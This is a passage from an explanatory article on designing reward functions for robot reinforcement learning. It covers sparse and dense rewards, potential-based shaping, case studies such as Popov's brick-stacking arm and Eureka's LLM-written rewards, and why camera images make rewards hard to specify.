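# Specifying rewards for robot tasks: the difficulty of camera images and learning rewards from human answers

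## What must a robot be told before it can learn a task by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a machine learns to act through trial and error. The robot tries movements, receives a number after each one that scores the resulting situation, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function. Somebody has to supply it, because nothing in a robot's motors or camera marks one arrangement of objects as better than another. Reward specification means turning what a person wants done into such a rule.

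One example is the task in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), in which a robot arm learns to push a mug onto a coaster. In the simulated version, the arm's hand moves only in a flat plane, the mug starts anywhere in an area of 20 by 15 centimetres, and an attempt succeeds if the mug ends within 3 centimetres of the goal. In the version on a real arm with seven joints, the mug must end up completely on the coaster.

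### States, actions and the total reward

The state is the true condition of the scene, meaning where the mug, the coaster and the arm are and how fast each is moving. The observation is what the sensors measure of it. In the simulated mug task, the observation is only a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels, without even the angles of the arm's joints. Different states can produce the same observation. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could belong to many different places in a building. On the table, if the arm blocks the camera's view of the coaster, the coaster's position is still part of the state but is missing from the image. Many researchers, including Singh and colleagues, simplify by treating the image as if it were the state, and the formulas below do the same by writing $s$ for both.

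At each time step $t$ the robot takes an action $a_t$, which here is a command for where the hand should move next. The policy, written $\pi(a_t|s_t)$, is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. It usually takes the form of a neural network that gives a probability to each possible action. One recorded attempt at the task, from the starting position to the last step $T$, is a rollout: a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1$ and so on. The reward function attaches a number $r(s_t, a_t)$ to each step, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward:

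$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ stands for a rollout, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all the rollouts the policy might produce. The formula needs an average because the mug starts in a different place each time and the policy picks its actions partly by chance.

The reward function $r$ is the only part of this formula that can account for what the person cares about, so it has to cover all of it. If the mug's owner would mind a chipped handle but $r$ doesn't penalize chips, a policy that bangs the mug across the table scores as well as a gentle one.

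Most algorithms also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1, so that earlier success is worth more. Murphy calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Singh and colleagues also used 0.99 for the mug task.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Let $d$ be the distance in centimetres between the mug and its goal on the coaster. A sparse reward gives 1 on success and 0 otherwise:

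$$r_{\text{sparse}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A dense reward gives a different number for every position, for instance the negative distance:

$$r_{\text{dense}} = -d$$

Suppose a push moves the mug from 12 centimetres away to 10. The dense reward rises from −12 to −10, which gives the algorithm evidence that the push was good. The sparse reward stays at 0, as it would after a push in the wrong direction.

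Sparse rewards are slow to learn from because a new policy moves the arm more or less at random. Nearly all of its rollouts add up to zero, and comparing zeros gives no direction for improvement. If random pushing landed the mug on the coaster once in a thousand rollouts on average, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no reward in the first thousand. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (Lanier and McAleer, 2019) notes that random exploration becomes less likely to find the goal as the task gets longer. The paper works on stacking several blocks, which requires a series of correct steps.

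In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used a puzzle without a robot to isolate the problem of sparse rewards. Each action flips one bit in a row of $n$ bits, each 0 or 1, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so a learner that flips bits at random will in practice never reach the target. The standard algorithm they tested solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. They also tested a standard algorithm for continuous movements on a simulated arm that had to push a box to within 7 centimetres of a target. With a sparse reward, that algorithm failed too.

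Their reward runs from −1 to 0, while the mug's runs from 0 to 1. If all rollouts have the same length, this shifts every total by the same constant and doesn't change how policies rank. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) also uses −1 and 0, and describes the same problem. A rollout that never reaches the goal scores −1 at every step, which gives little information about how the actions should change.

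A first success may teach the robot little about its early moves. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end and a discount factor of 0.9. The algorithm estimates the total reward each move will lead to, and all the estimates start at zero. The first attempt that reaches the end changes only the estimate for the move out of the last cell, which becomes 1. The next attempt raises the estimate for the move before it to 0.9, and the attempt after that raises the estimate for the first cell's move to 0.81. A push across a table takes many more than three steps, so the arm has to reach the coaster repeatedly before its early movements get any credit. When Singh and colleagues gave their simulated arm a sparse reward that was always correct, it learned the mug task in only some of five runs.

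A dense reward does not always solve the problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried several rewards based on the distance between box and target, and none of them worked. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push lowered the reward and leaving the box alone did not. Designing a reward that guides a robot to the goal is called reward shaping, and it is a skill in itself.

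### Binary classifiers

The sparse reward needs only a yes or a no: is the mug on the coaster? A binary classifier is a program that answers questions of this form. For the mug it would be a neural network that takes an image and returns a number $p$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image shows success. Its training data are images with labels, $y = 1$ for a mug on the coaster and $y = 0$ for anything else. The usual measure of its error on one image is the cross-entropy loss:

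$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for any given image, because either $y$ or $1-y$ is zero. If the image shows a mug standing on the coaster, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. Confident mistakes therefore add far more to the loss than hesitant ones. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the sum of these losses over all the labelled images.

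A threshold, say 0.5, turns the probability into a verdict of success or failure. A false positive is a failure classified as a success, such as a mug just beside the coaster, and a false negative is a success classified as a failure. Raising the threshold generally gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. If the classifier's output serves as the robot's reward, a false positive rewards the robot for missing the coaster, and a false negative withholds the reward when it has placed the mug correctly.

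### Learning from old attempts

Algorithms differ in which rollouts they can learn from. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) defines on-policy learning as learning in which every update relies on fresh data from the most recent version of the policy. Off-policy learning can also use data from earlier versions or from another source, such as a person steering the arm. An off-policy algorithm typically keeps its past experience in a replay buffer, a large store of single steps, each recorded as a state, the action taken, the reward and the state that followed. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a buffer with room for a million steps. According to Murphy, a buffer is useful because the algorithm can use each step many times, and because random draws mix steps from different moments, which makes training steadier than a run of near-identical neighbouring images would.

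The saving matters a lot on a physical robot. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic* that common on-policy algorithms need new samples for each update, and that even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps. The real mug task ran for 6,200 steps in about 90 minutes. At that pace, a million steps would take about ten days of continuous running.

Murphy explains that off-policy learning can become unstable when the algorithm also uses a neural network and bases its estimates of future reward on its own earlier estimates. In bad cases, the estimates grow without limit.

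A buffer also makes it possible to score old experience again under a different reward. When their arm failed to push the box to its target, Andrychowicz and colleagues stored the steps a second time with the place where the box had ended up as the target, so that the steps counted as a success at a different task. With this change, the algorithm that had failed learned to push the box almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues use a learned reward that changes during training, so they leave it out of the buffer and compute it again whenever the algorithm draws a step.

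### Rewarding randomness

A policy that settles early on one way of moving may never find a better one. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning counters this by adding a bonus for randomness to the objective:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\,r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\,\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))$ is the average of $-\log \pi(a_t|s_t)$ over actions drawn from the policy. It is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and small when the policy nearly always picks the same one. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how heavily entropy counts relative to reward, and as it shrinks to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. According to Haarnoja and colleagues, the added entropy makes the policy explore more widely while still giving up on clearly hopeless actions, and when several actions look equally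 good, the policy keeps using all of them. For example, if the arm can bring the mug to the coaster equally well by two routes, it continues to use both.

Because of the bonus for randomness, whoever writes the reward has to consider its scale. Under the ordinary objective, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the maximum-entropy objective, it makes randomness count for a tenth as much relative to the reward, which can change the best policy. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), reports that a badly chosen temperature, the weight on the bonus, can drastically degrade performance, and adds a procedure that adjusts it automatically during training.

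Soft actor-critic, the algorithm developed in these two papers, trains a "critic" network on steps from the replay buffer to estimate how much reward and entropy will follow each action. It then shifts the policy, the "actor", towards actions with the highest estimates, while the entropy bonus keeps the policy's choices varied.

### Ways to convey a task

Nothing in this machinery is specific to mugs. Singh and colleagues used the same algorithm to teach an arm to drape a cloth over a box and to put a book on a shelf, and what set the tasks apart was the information about success that people supplied. Such information can describe how to do a task or only what the result should be, a distinction that Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) draw in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. People have several ways to provide it:

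- Code: a programmer writes the reward as a formula, such as the negative distance from mug to coaster.
- Demonstrations: a person performs the task, or steers the arm through it, while a computer records the movements.
- A goal image: a person supplies one picture of the scene as it should look at the end.
- Success examples: a person supplies a set of images of finished tasks, with no record of how the mug got there.
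- Answers to questions: the robot shows a person something it has done, and the person says, for instance, whether it counts as success.

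## Why is a reward function hard to write by hand?

Inside a simulator, a program has the exact position of every object at every step, so a programmer can write any reward that depends on distances, heights or angles without worrying about cameras. Writing a good reward is still hard, as even a formula with two terms shows.

### A pushing reward with two terms

Fu and colleagues used such a formula as a yardstick for their own learned reward. In their simulated task, an arm with seven joints has to push a block to a goal position. The hand-written reward at each step is

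$$r = -0.2\,\lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{arm}}\rVert - \lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{goal}}\rVert$$

where each pair of double bars stands for the distance between two positions.

The second term expresses the task, and is the same kind of dense reward as the negative distance in the mug example. On its own it gives no guidance until the arm touches the block, because it doesn't change until the block moves. The first term provides guidance before then by rising as the hand approaches the block. To write it, the programmer had to know that the arm moves the block by touching it and that the arm is unlikely to touch it by chance early in training. The programmer also had to choose the number 0.2, which sets how much approaching the block counts relative to moving it, because the instruction "push the block to the goal" doesn't specify it.

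A wrong weight can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the goal lies slightly beyond the arm's reach, so that the arm has to shove the block and let it slide the last 10 centimetres. When hand and block touch, their centres are 5 centimetres apart. The arm can either rest against the block at the edge of its reach, 10 centimetres short of the goal, or shove the block onto the goal and end up 15 centimetres away from it. The reward per step in these two final positions depends on the weight of the first term:

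| Weight | Hand on block, 10 cm short | Block on goal, hand 15 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −11 | −3 |
| 2 | −20 | −30 |

With a weight of 2, the policy with the highest total reward keeps the robot's hand on the block and never finishes the task. With a weight of 1, finishing the task earns more. Very small weights also rank the two outcomes correctly but give little guidance at the start. Moving the hand from 30 centimetres away to 5 raises the reward by 5 points with a weight of 0.2, but by only 0.025 with a weight of 0.001, a gain that a bonus for random movement could easily exceed.

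Even with a sensible weight, the formula doesn't account for which side of the block the hand is on. A hand between the block and the goal can only push the block away from the goal. To get to the other side, it first has to move away from the block, which lowers the reward.

The extra term was still worth having. Fu and colleagues report that their learned reward performed clearly better than a sparse one on this task and about as well as the hand-written formula.

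### Which extra terms are safe to add?

The hand-to-block term is an example of reward shaping. The programmer adds it to speed up learning, although the hand's position isn't part of the goal. Such an addition can change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

Let the potential $\Phi(s)$ be any function that gives a number to each state. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the safe extra reward is

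$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

with $\gamma$ the discount factor. The robot thus receives extra reward for a change in potential and not for being at a high potential. Adding up the extra rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the policy does. The last potential fades as $\gamma^T$ shrinks, or the programmer can set it to zero at the end of every rollout. What remains is the same constant for every policy from a given start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

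*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares the potential to a landscape, where a route that returns to its starting point gains no height. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that the result also holds regardless of how the world responds to the robot's actions. A programmer can therefore use it without knowing how the block slides.

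Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them, any other change can make a worse policy score highest in some environment. To use such a change safely, a programmer has to know more about the environment.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a small example of a term that breaks the rule. A cyclist moves along a row of positions towards a goal. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the programmer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. Without a time limit or a discount, the cyclist can collect more than 100 points without ever reaching the goal. Giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes this, because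 a step back then subtracts an extra 3 points and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

A real precedent for this example appears in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where the learner received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. According to the passage Klassen quotes, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Fu and colleagues mention a similar textbook case, in which a robot vacuum cleaner receives a reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, so it could earn more by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and collecting it again.

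The first term of the pushing formula also breaks the rule, because it penalizes the robot at every step for the distance itself. If the term is turned into a potential, even the bad weight of 2 does little harm. With $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity, the robot now loses 20 points once for shoving the block away from the hand, while the block-to-goal term is 10 points higher at every step afterwards. From the third step on, shoving the block gives a higher total reward than not shoving it.

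### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how soon the robot finds it. For example, a potential of zero everywhere satisfies the rule but leaves the reward unchanged, so the robot learns no faster.

Wiewiora studied Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. He proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as using no extra reward and raising the initial estimates by $\Phi$. A potential is therefore a first guess at how promising each state is, and a poor guess can slow learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the total reward obtainable from each state under the best policy. But a programmer who knew that would have more or less solved the task already. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement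 Learning*, add that the benefit also depends on the algorithm's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simulated humanoid learning to run in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They compared three common shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 60 centimetres and symmetrical legs, with the same terms rewritten as potentials. The potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they made tuning much easier. The potential version worked about equally well when the team varied each weight between one-tenth and ten times its tuned value. With a large weight on an ordinary term, the robot satisfied that term but ran worse. The term for an upright torso interfered most with running, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

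To keep training stable, Jeon and colleagues had to leave the discount factor out of the shaping term, which strictly speaking gives up the guarantee. With the factor included and $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot whose potential stays at 5 loses 0.05 points per step, even though its state is no worse. Their experience suggests that basing shaping terms on potentials is good practice, but someone still has to decide what the terms should be.

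### The brick that the arm flipped over

Tasks with several stages need more terms, and each one is another chance for a mistake. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one within 7.5 seconds. The learning program received the exact position and orientation of both bricks. The reward had three fixed levels:

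| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

Two other terms varied smoothly. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards the stacking position.

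When rewarded only for stacking, the arm learned nothing. Adding a reward for grasping taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching as well made it grasp much sooner, but it progressed no further. It learned to stack only with the full set of reward terms, including the smooth ones.

Popov and colleagues describe several failures from the design process. The grasp condition relies on the assumption that a brick 3 centimetres above the table must be in the gripper. In one version of the reward, the code used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm collected the grasp reward by flipping the brick over. In another, the arm learned a grip that satisfied the reach and grasp terms but could not be used for stacking.

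In another failure, the arm kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With the values in the table and 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25 points, while stacking it after three steps without reward earns 97. But until the arm completes a stack, trying to stack only loses it the grasp reward. A reward function can therefore rank the finished behaviours correctly and still steer the learner away from the best one.

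The bricks' exact positions were known throughout. The team also found that it could rely less on shaping by starting some attempts partway through the task. When each attempt began at a random point along the path of an already trained policy, the simple stacking reward was enough, and the arm learned the task within a million steps. This method requires a policy that can already do the task, or a person who can guide the arm through it.

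### How experts go about it

A programmer rarely gets a reward right on the first attempt. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. According to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 89 percent of them also said their rewards were suboptimal.

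Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people who had all used or studied reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to train a simulated creature in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is for it to spend as few of the 200 steps hungry as possible. Participants received 40 dollars, and the ten best could earn 10 more.

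The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53 percent of the participants submitted numbers that failed to encode the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, but only 47 percent still worked when they were in opposite corners. The task was so hard for the first 12 participants that the researchers shrank the grid from 6 by 6 squares to 4 by 4 for the rest.

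One participant's choice shows what went wrong:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

A learning algorithm adds rewards up over time, so the best policy under these numbers is to stay by the water and drink forever. A hungry creature there collects 0.3 points at almost every step, while a walk to the food risks thirst and its penalty. The numbers do look reasonable as a ranking of situations, since being fed and not thirsty is best and being hungry and thirsty is worst. Of the 30 participants, 83 percent talked about the reward as such a ranking, and only 30 percent ever mentioned that rewards accumulate.

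All the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, so shaping wasn't necessary here, but 97 percent of the participants shaped their rewards anyway.

Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice when the researchers tested both with standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the same reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reordered the ranking of 5,196 reward functions.

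The study covers a single artificial task, and a robotics team would spend more than an hour. But a robot's reward usually has many more than four numbers to get wrong.

### Letting a language model write the code

A language model can do much of the work of designing a reward if that work consists of writing a short program, running it and revising it. L2R, an early system from 2023, used one model to describe the desired motion by filling in a template and a second to turn that description into calls to reward components that people had already written. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, dropped the templates and had GPT-4 write the whole reward function.

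Eureka gives GPT-4 a one-line task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate whose code runs and measures how well the policy does the task. It then returns the best candidate to GPT-4 with a record of how each term of the reward changed during training, which can show that one term never changed. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions, and the process continues for five rounds in total. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, for up to 400 candidates per task.

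Eureka was tested on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 83 percent of the tasks, its rewards outperformed those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. L2R did much worse than Eureka on the complicated tasks, although it could use components of the human-written rewards. A simulated hand trained with Eureka's rewards on increasingly difficult exercises learned to spin a pen.

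This is still trial and error, but much faster and with better records. Ma and colleagues trained policies from all the final rewards with the same algorithm and settings, so their results don't show whether Eureka avoids the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. The search also needs a person to supply a measure of success. For the 20 two-handed tasks, that measure was a test of whether the task was complete, written by the benchmark's designers. Eureka finds a reward that is easier to learn from than that test, but someone still has to write the test.

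The generated code also needs measurements of the scene as inputs. In one example, Eureka's reward for turning an object in the hand uses the object's position, orientation and speed of rotation, as well as the positions of the fingertips. Text2Reward (Xie and colleagues, 2024), which also turns a task description into an executable reward program, needs such inputs too. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but the code they write still cannot calculate the distance to a block without the block's position.

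Reward programs had become one of several established approaches by July 2026, when Zhang, Wu and colleagues published *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of rewards that measure how far a task has advanced. The survey describes reward programs as flexible and easy to inspect. It finds them most practical in simulation or in specially instrumented set-ups, since the variables they need are often noisy, incomplete or unavailable elsewhere. Many of the newer systems it covers instead use vision-language models, which take both images and text, to judge progress from camera images.

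### Could robots do all their learning in simulation?

A robot needs its reward function only during training. If the real robot can't measure the positions that the reward depends on, engineers can therefore train the policy in a simulator, which stores those positions in memory, and then copy it to the robot. The policy can learn to act from simulated camera images even if the reward uses exact positions.

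Simulation is also fast. Jeon and colleagues simulated 4,096 humanoids at once and trained a running policy in about half an hour, so trying another set of reward weights takes little time. Popov and colleagues report that in early experiments, performance and learning speed on the physical arm generally matched the simulation well.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder bets that this route will win. The essay argues from the history of language models, which first learned by imitating text and became more reliable through reinforcement learning. Robot models trained on human examples now have similar reliability problems, and having people correct them on every new task would take too much work. Vedder proposes bringing real situations into a conventional simulator, training a policy there with reinforcement learning and returning it to the robot.

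The analogy with language models is weakest for rewards. A program can often check a language model's answer to a maths problem by comparing it with the known solution. For a new household task, somebody has to build the objects in the simulator, make them behave realistically and write a test for success. Training in a simulator does not prevent mistakes in the reward, like the one that led Popov and colleagues' simulated arm to flip its brick. But it makes them easier to find, because nothing breaks and the designer can rerun the experiment the same afternoon.

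Once the policy moves from simulation to a real robot, the hand-written reward cannot be computed unless something measures where the block is. If the real block is heavier or more slippery than the simulated one and the policy starts to fail, a robot without that measurement cannot use the reward to keep learning, or even to detect the failure. Popov and colleagues point out that locating their two bricks on a physical table would take extra equipment. Fu and colleagues say their pushing reward is also impossible to compute without the block's position, which a robot learning in the real world usually doesn't have.

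## Why do camera images make the problem harder?

The distance from mug to coaster is easy to calculate from their positions, but a camera doesn't supply positions. In the real mug task of Singh and colleagues, each observation is a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 21,168 numbers, none of which is the mug's position.

### The circularity argument

An engineer could write a program that finds the mug and the coaster in the image, then apply the distance formula to its output. Singh and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of learning from images. Traditional robot software has one part that locates objects and another that decides how to move. End-to-end learning replaces both with a single network that turns pixels into movements, so engineers don't have to build the part that locates objects. But if the reward depends on the mug's position,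 they have to build that part anyway to train the network.

The reward is then only as accurate as the program that locates the objects. If the program identifies the mug's shadow as the mug, the robot learns to put the shadow on the coaster. Singh and colleagues add that practice improves the policy but not this program.

As with training in simulation, engineers can partly avoid the problem by fitting a laboratory table with extra sensors, training the policy there on camera images, and then using the policy without those sensors. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, recounts that most earlier work with deep reinforcement learning on real robots either used specialized sensors or was limited to tasks that could be scored with the robot's internal sensors. Researchers tracked liquids with thermal cameras, followed moving objects with motion-capture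 systems, and attached accelerometers to doors to measure their motion. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, also mention using a scale for pouring tasks and tracking a pancake with motion capture.

Such instruments measure a stand-in for success. A scale under a glass measures how much liquid reaches the glass, but not how much spills on the table. Someone also has to choose and install the instruments again for each task, since an accelerometer on a door handle doesn't help with a task involving a pancake.

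### Comparing pixels with a goal image

A person could instead photograph the finished task and let the computer compare every new image with this goal image. Nobody then has to write a program that locates the mug. If $s_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the current image and $g_i$ its value in the goal image, the simplest such reward is

$$r(s) = -\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - g_i)^2}$$

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. In a black-and-white image of 84 by 84 pixels, the table is white, with a value of 1, and the mug and the arm are black, with a value of 0. The mug covers 100 pixels and the arm 1,500. In the goal image, the mug stands on the coaster with the arm next to it. When an object moves far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, the pixels change both where it was and where it is now.

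| Scene | Pixels that differ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster, arm elsewhere | 3,000, by 1 each | −54.8 |
| Mug off coaster, arm as in the goal image | 200, by 1 each | −14.1 |
| Mug on coaster, arm as in the goal image, light 20 percent dimmer | 5,456, by 0.2 each | −14.8 |

The only failure in the table gets the highest reward. A small arm movement is enough to cause this. If the arm moves off more than 100 of the 1,500 pixels it occupied and onto as many new ones, a finished task gets a lower reward than a misplaced mug.

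The reward also gives little guidance on where to move the mug. In the second row, it stays at −14.1 whether the mug is just beside its place or at the far end of the table, as long as the mug's outline doesn't overlap the one in the goal image. This makes it hardly better than a sparse reward for placing the mug. It is much more informative about the arm, so the robot will mainly learn to copy the arm's pose.

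Xie and colleagues compared pixel distance with a success classifier trained on many other tasks and adapted with five images of the new one. In a three-dimensional game environment where the task was to reach a particular object, pixel distance succeeded in 33 percent of trials and the classifier in 78 percent. Pixel distance did reasonably well at shaping a simulated rope, but they attribute this to clean images with a fixed background and don't expect it to carry over to real images with new objects. For their real robot, they trained the classifier on images with the arm in random positions, because "a good objective should ignore the position of the arm".

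### One picture, many acceptable outcomes

Even if a program could compare the objects in two images perfectly, a goal image would still be a poor description of many tasks. In one task from Singh and colleagues, a robot arm starts from a random position holding a book and has to put it into any empty slot on a shelf. Suppose two slots are empty and the goal image shows the book in the left one. Putting the book in the right slot then counts as a failure, even though it completes the task, and an arm that starts on the right has to carry the book past that slot to reach the left one.

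Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on success examples with the book in either place. The robot then usually chose the nearest slot, where it could collect the most reward.

Two goal images would also have been enough here, with a reward for closeness to the nearer one. Xie and colleagues scored pixel distance this way, using the nearest of five images. But the number of images needed grows quickly when several things can vary. A fork to the right of a plate is correctly placed wherever the plate is. If the plate could be in 50 places and the arm in 50 positions, covering every combination would take 2,500 images.

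A single picture also does not show which of its features matter. In the rope task, only the shape matters, and the rope can be any colour and lie anywhere on the table. But a photograph of a red rope curled up in a corner could equally mean "make this shape" or "put the rope in this corner".

### Using the robot's own position

A robot can measure its joint angles and calculate its hand's position from them. A reward based on that position therefore needs no camera or extra sensors, and it is enough for some tasks, such as reaching for a point.

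Singh and colleagues tried this on a miniature version of laying a tablecloth. The arm starts out holding a cloth above a box and has to drape it over the box without crumpling or wrinkling it. For comparison with their own method, they trained a policy that received only the hand's position and was penalized for the hand's distance from a goal position. The hand reached the goal in a straight line, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box. No straight path can do the task, because the result depends on how the cloth falls and drags along the way.

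The comparison changed two things at once, because this policy could not see the cloth and received no reward for draping it. Adding a camera would probably not have helped, since a straight line reduces the distance fastest and the reward would still have favored it over a detour. A better reward formula is also hard to write, because cloth can fold in many ways and a few coordinates don't describe its shape.

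### What a single image leaves out

Sometimes the current image doesn't contain enough information to judge the task. From a camera close to table height, a mug in front of the coaster can look like a mug on top of it. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) recorded a pair of robot arms picking up a sponge, passing it from one arm to the other and scrubbing a plate. The demonstration succeeded, but their learned reward tracked it poorly. They suspect three causes: the arms hid part of the sponge, the camera had a poor view, and the training data included no robots with two arms.

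Even a perfect view of the scene can leave out what happened earlier. In their July 2026 survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues describe progress as "latent and history-dependent", meaning hidden and dependent on earlier events. When a robot has to pick up and place several objects, the first and second pick may look nearly identical, although the second comes later in the task. The final result can also be ambiguous, since soup that a robot has salted twice looks like soup it has salted once.

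Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, work through a small example of what this does to a learned reward. A robot opens a drawer, puts something in and withdraws its hand. One image occurs twice: first when the hand reaches for the drawer, four steps before the end, and again when the hand withdraws, one step before the end. A network that estimates the remaining steps from single images has to give the same answer both times, so it learns the average, 2.5. Suppose the other estimates are correct and the reward for each move is the drop in estimated steps:

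| Image | Steps left | Estimate | Reward for the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hand near drawer | 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Second image after the start | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Third image after the start | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Hand near drawer again | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | |

Every move is correct and should earn 1, but two of the five lower the total.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent images instead of one, which would let it tell the two visits apart. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues write that a short window of images helps little if the decisive event happened before the window began. They call for a compact memory of which parts of the task are complete, which are pending and which the robot has undone. They also warn that a model can be unsafe if it always returns a confident score, even when an object is hidden or the history is missing.

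### Learned distances between images

Long before these proposals, researchers looked for a better way to measure how far an image is from a goal image. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) points out that similar arrangements of objects can look extremely different pixel by pixel. It proposes a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a reward based on the distance between embeddings. But compression alone doesn't separate important details from unimportant ones. Xie and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct images. Using distances between its embeddings led to success in 44 percent of the navigation trials, which was better than using pixels but far worse than using the classifier. On the rope task, the embeddings did slightly worse than pixels.

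Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an embedding in which distance stands for time. Their network, VIP, learned from Ego4D, a large collection of videos that show people's everyday activities from their own point of view. The training procedure takes a stretch of video and treats its last frame as the goal $g$. If $\phi(o)$ is the embedding of a frame $o$, the distance to the goal is $d(o) = \lVert \phi(o) - \phi(g) \rVert$. Training pulls the first frame's embedding towards the goal's and at the same time pushes neighbouring frames towards the relation

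$$d(o_t) = 1 + \gamma\, d(o_{t+1})$$

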